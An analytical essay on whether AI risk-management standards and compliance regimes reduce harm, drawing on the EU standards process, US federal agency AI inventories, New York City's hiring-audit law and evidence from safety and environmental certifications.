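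The Commission also cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. An independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners want consultants to disclose whom they represent. The Commission holds no official statistics on participation, and the members' list it can see omits their professional affiliations. Counting experts would also not show who drafted the important clauses. Nobody outside the committee can tell from the public evidence whether large companies dominate it.

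The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for any particular view of the committee. Once a standard has legal effect, the drafting is over and comments come too late. The Commission objects that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for greater transparency.

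The last objection is that people have to pay to read rules with legal effect. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German and English edition of the draft risk-management standard starts at €173.40. NIST's framework is free. DIN's charge is small for a software company but a real obstacle for a refused applicant or a local advice centre, and a company that follows several standards has to buy each one.

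EU law partly resolves this objection. In 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has cited them. Since October 2026, anyone should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission free of charge, though drafts are still for sale.

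Publishing a document online is more useful than giving people a right to request it. The Commission took three and a half months to answer Corporate Europe Observatory's May 2025 request for documents about JTC 21. An applicant with a deadline for her complaint could not wait that long. The EU could pay the standards bodies for the right to publish every cited standard online, which would also make it easier for outsiders to notice weak standards.

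## Whether such frameworks reduce harm

A lender can follow a framework and gain legal credit for doing so, yet still refuse as many good borrowers as before. If its baseline requires an impact assessment for its credit model, it complies by writing one, even a poor one copied mostly from the supplier's brochure. Even a good assessment protects nobody if the lender changes nothing in response. Whether organisations comply, whether they do the work well and whether harm falls are therefore separate questions. There is a fair amount of evidence on compliance and some on quality. Direct evidence on harm is very hard to find, and the nearest substitute is evidence from factories.

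### Federal agencies after the deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters at the news site asked 28 agencies what they had done. The article gives no totals, but it describes 15 of the agencies:

| Agency | Its answer | What the record showed |
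|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place | One high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | In compliance | Details for 90 deployed uses; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Guardrails in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring unfinished, no independent review |
| State | No uses shut down | One high-impact use retired; no appeal process listed for the other two |
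| Environmental Protection Agency | Still checking | One use reclassified; its one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement |
| Energy | No comment | Two uses reclassified, one waiver |
| General Services Administration | Nothing shut down for non-compliance | Inventory does not sort uses by risk |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration (SBA) | No high-impact uses identified | |
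| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No updated inventory |

Only the Departments of Labor and Veterans Affairs claimed full compliance and had no obvious gap in their records. A NASA spokesperson said the proper guardrails were in place, but the agency's inventory listed two practices as unfinished. The SBA's inspector general later disputed that agency's view that it had no high-impact uses.

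Agencies reclassified uses more readily than they sought waivers. Energy moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant out of the high-impact category. This may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision. The only waiver in the article, also at Energy, exempts a document search tool from independent review, even though the tool was not high-impact. Waivers are probably rare because an agency has to justify and renew them, whereas a reclassified use is no longer subject to the requirements.

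### The Homeland Security inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown, but its problems began earlier. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies, including DHS. The department had improved by February 2026, when GAO found that its January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

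However, an agency can pass a check of its inventory's required fields by truthfully recording that it has not met the requirements. Immigration officers were already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs of their faces, when its January inventory entry recorded, according to FedScoop, that the impact assessment was still unfinished.

In a 12 June update, DHS answered the question about monitoring for the app with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no error rate or other results. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency within DHS that uses the app, says it does not test or evaluate the face-matching models. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the inventory gives the public too little information to assess the risks and effects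 of particular systems. This criticism does not contradict GAO, which checked whether DHS had supplied the information, not whether the systems worked.

The inventory also became less informative in places. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares the January version with one that DHS posted in July. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its description of the tool's safeguards. ICE had moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025, and had also deleted the tool's safeguard fields. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration raised one screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but called an appeal process not applicable.

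ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely a non-citizen was to abscond. DHS gave no reason, and ICE might have dropped the tool because it was not much use. If the baseline prompted this, it could be the best result in the inventory, because removing a bad system may be the most effective thing a baseline does.

An earlier inspector general's audit found 66 AI uses that DHS had listed internally but left out of its public reporting without formal justification. Lawfare reports that ICE ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory showed 23. DHS can also exempt a listed system from the requirements by pointing to human review. Froude (2026) calls this practice a fallacy in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Under Vought's memorandum, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which supports her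 view.

A new DHS directive may weaken the rules further. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the directive took effect in September 2026 and lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the stricter conditions in Vought's memorandum should still apply to the minimum practices, but they would not protect the department's own additional rules.

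Governments often follow through poorly, and not always out of bad faith. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) notes that earlier assessments had found weak and inconsistent implementation of federal AI directives. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found problems with staffing and collaboration at the Defense Department four years after the department had set out 64 lines of work on responsible AI. GAO's recommendations included deciding how often the responsible officials should meet.

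### New York City's hiring law

New York City has a longer record with private companies. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no limit on how much bias a tool may show in the audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search online for employers' audit reports and notices in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

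The study does not show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether any of these conditions applies. An employer with no visible audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have posted the audit where outsiders can't easily find it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up question, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

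The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the city enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results, published in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that on one call, staff told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

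The 17 problems are potential violations and may involve fewer than 17 companies. But all 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful employers. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations. This seems a mistake, because candidates who do not know that a tool ranked them cannot complain about it.

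New York City has a similar problem with its own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use.

### The quality of the audits

An employer may publish an audit and still learn little about its hiring tool. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. The law's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

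Wright and colleagues had found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. This apparently much better result can be reconciled with the other finding because each audit contains many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and all 14 combinations has 23. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of being low, about half of all such audits would contain at least one low ratio (1 − 0.97^23). People who quote either figure should say whether they are counting ratios or audits.

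Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 45 out of 130, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.15.

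Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit disclosed the number of applicants with missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, that share would fall to 28%. Even 28% is high enough that a published ratio of 0.85 should not reassure readers who don't know how many applicants it leaves out.

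The law allows auditors to use invented test data when there is too little data on real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on invented data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results cannot measure how the hiring tool treats people. Another auditor said tools had "passed" various standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

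Published audits may also be skewed towards favourable results. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Suppose 50 of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish two of those 50 audits and 20 of the other 50, 91% of the published audits will show a ratio of 0.8 or higher.

Some of the people who study these audits have a stake in them. *Auditing the Audits* has six authors, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on the issue, though the paper's data and code are public. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells such audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in the sample.

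Comparable studies of AI impact assessments, or of companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001, are hard to find. The standard is only three years old, so few certificates can have completed a three-year cycle. Without such studies, the lender has no statistical reason to expect a certified supplier's credit model to refuse fewer good borrowers.

### Evidence from older standards

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the New York law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Researchers know more about two older management-system standards that work much like ISO/IEC 42001. OHSAS 18001 covered workplace safety until ISO 45001 replaced it, and ISO 14001 covers environmental management. Researchers can use official records of injuries and pollution to compare certified and uncertified firms.

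The main difficulty in measuring the effect of certification is that well-run firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that before any factory was certified, those that later got a certificate had 3.2 injuries per 100 workers a year and the others had 4.2. If the rates then fell to 3 and 4, certified factories would have a quarter fewer injuries than uncertified ones, but the certificate would have made no difference, because both groups improved by 0.2. A study therefore needs figures from before certification and a similar group of uncertified firms for comparison.

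*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) links OHSAS 18001 certificates to official injury data for American workplaces. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but injuries and illnesses also fell by about 20% after certification compared with similar workplaces.

Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the study controlled for each facility's record of pollution and compliance.

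A standard may do less to reduce harms it does not target. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a standard for the quality of products and services. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. If the same is true of AI, a management system that focuses mainly on the supplier's own objectives will do little to protect loan applicants.

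These studies are reasonably encouraging, but matching and statistical controls cannot remove selection bias completely. For example, a new factory manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and repair the dangerous machines. Researchers would then credit the certificate with repairs she would have made anyway.

Averages also hide large differences between firms. Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the system was ceremonial and had little to do with daily work. Aravind and Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental results than those that implemented it poorly. An average reduction of 20% could therefore mean that injuries fell by 40% at half the certified firms and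 did not fall at the rest. A buyer cannot tell from the certificate which kind of firm it is dealing with.

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Wright and colleagues cite it among research that found false pollution data from both regulated firms and their auditors. Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these factories polluted less.

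Organizations seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification still choose and pay their own auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. Assigning auditors at random would be a fairly cheap improvement.

Government inspections can also reduce harm. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares Californian workplaces that the state randomly chose for inspection with similar eligible workplaces it did not choose. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The inspectors could impose fines, so the result supports binding baselines more than voluntary ones.

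### What carries over to AI

A management system may work less well for harms that nobody sees, because the checking stage of the plan-do-check-act cycle depends on someone counting failures. An injured worker knows that she is hurt, and in many countries her employer has to record it, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan usually knows only that the lender refused her. According to EconoTimes, the current White House memorandum omits the 2024 version's explicit requirement to assess whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, and an agency that does not look for these differences is unlikely to find them.

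Incentives also differ. Injuries cost an employer money through compensation claims and lost working days, so it has a financial reason to reduce them. In the credit model example, each wrongful refusal costs the lender $60 and the applicant $500. This is closer to pollution, where most of the harm falls on people outside the firm. The ISO 14001 results are therefore more relevant to lending than the larger and better-measured effect on injuries, and the Gujarat experiment is even more relevant.

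AI systems are in some ways easier to test and correct than workplaces. A lender can run last year's applications through a new model in an afternoon, whereas a factory cannot repeat last year's accidents with a safer machine. One correction to the model can also change thousands of later decisions, while a safety manager may have to persuade each worker separately. A good AI baseline could therefore reduce harm more than a safety standard does, provided that the lender measures wrongful refusals. It would be unwise to use the 20% figure to estimate the effect of an AI baseline, which could be larger or smaller.

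### A study that could settle the question

Consumer lending would be a good place for a decisive study, because lenders make many similar decisions. Suppose 60 lenders agree to adopt the same baseline, and a regulator draws lots to decide when each one starts:

| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lenders | No baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 20 lenders | No baseline | No baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
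| 20 lenders | No baseline | No baseline | No baseline | Baseline |

The lottery addresses selection bias by preventing the most careful lenders from choosing to go first. Every lender eventually adopts the baseline, so the study only delays protection for some applicants.

An independent team should measure the outcome the same way at all 60 lenders from the first year. Each year it could take 2,000 files of past borrowers who repaid, change the names and mix them into each lender's ordinary work. The model and the loan officers would process the files as usual, and the team would count how many the lender refused. At six minutes per file, this would take about 200 hours of officers' time at each lender. The team should not know which lenders have started. The small random sample of approved loans described earlier would cover the kinds of applicant whom lenders normally refuse.

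Data from a single lender could not show whether the baseline reduces wrongful refusals. A drop from 1% to 0.8% would lower the count in 2,000 files from 20 to 16, which could easily be chance. With the same drop, the first 20 lenders to adopt the baseline would refuse about 320 good borrowers instead of 400 across 40,000 test files in the study's second year. The other 40 lenders would still refuse about 800 in 80,000. If the lenders were otherwise alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 such studies. Real lenders differ, so the team should also compare each one with its own first year.

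The team should also count loans that borrowers could not repay, because a lender can eliminate wrongful refusals by approving everyone. Reviewers should also grade each lender's impact assessment. If the grades rose but wrongful refusals did not fall, the baseline would have improved little besides the paperwork. To test whether the Gujarat result holds in a new field, half the lenders could choose their own auditors while the regulator assigned auditors to the rest.

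Such a study would provide little evidence about rare harms. If each lender's chatbot revealed customers' data once every ten years, the 60 lenders would have about six cases a year, and a fall to three could be due to chance. To assess rare harms, regulators will have to rely on judgement, near-misses and attacks by testers.

Governments rarely choose at random who must follow a rule first, but they often introduce rules in stages. The EU's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for new credit models, but they will cover models already in use only if their design changes significantly after that date. The older models would make a poor comparison group because companies decide which models to change and when. National authorities could still spend the coming year measuring how often lenders refuse creditworthy applicants. If they wait until the duties apply, they will have no earlier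 figures to compare with.
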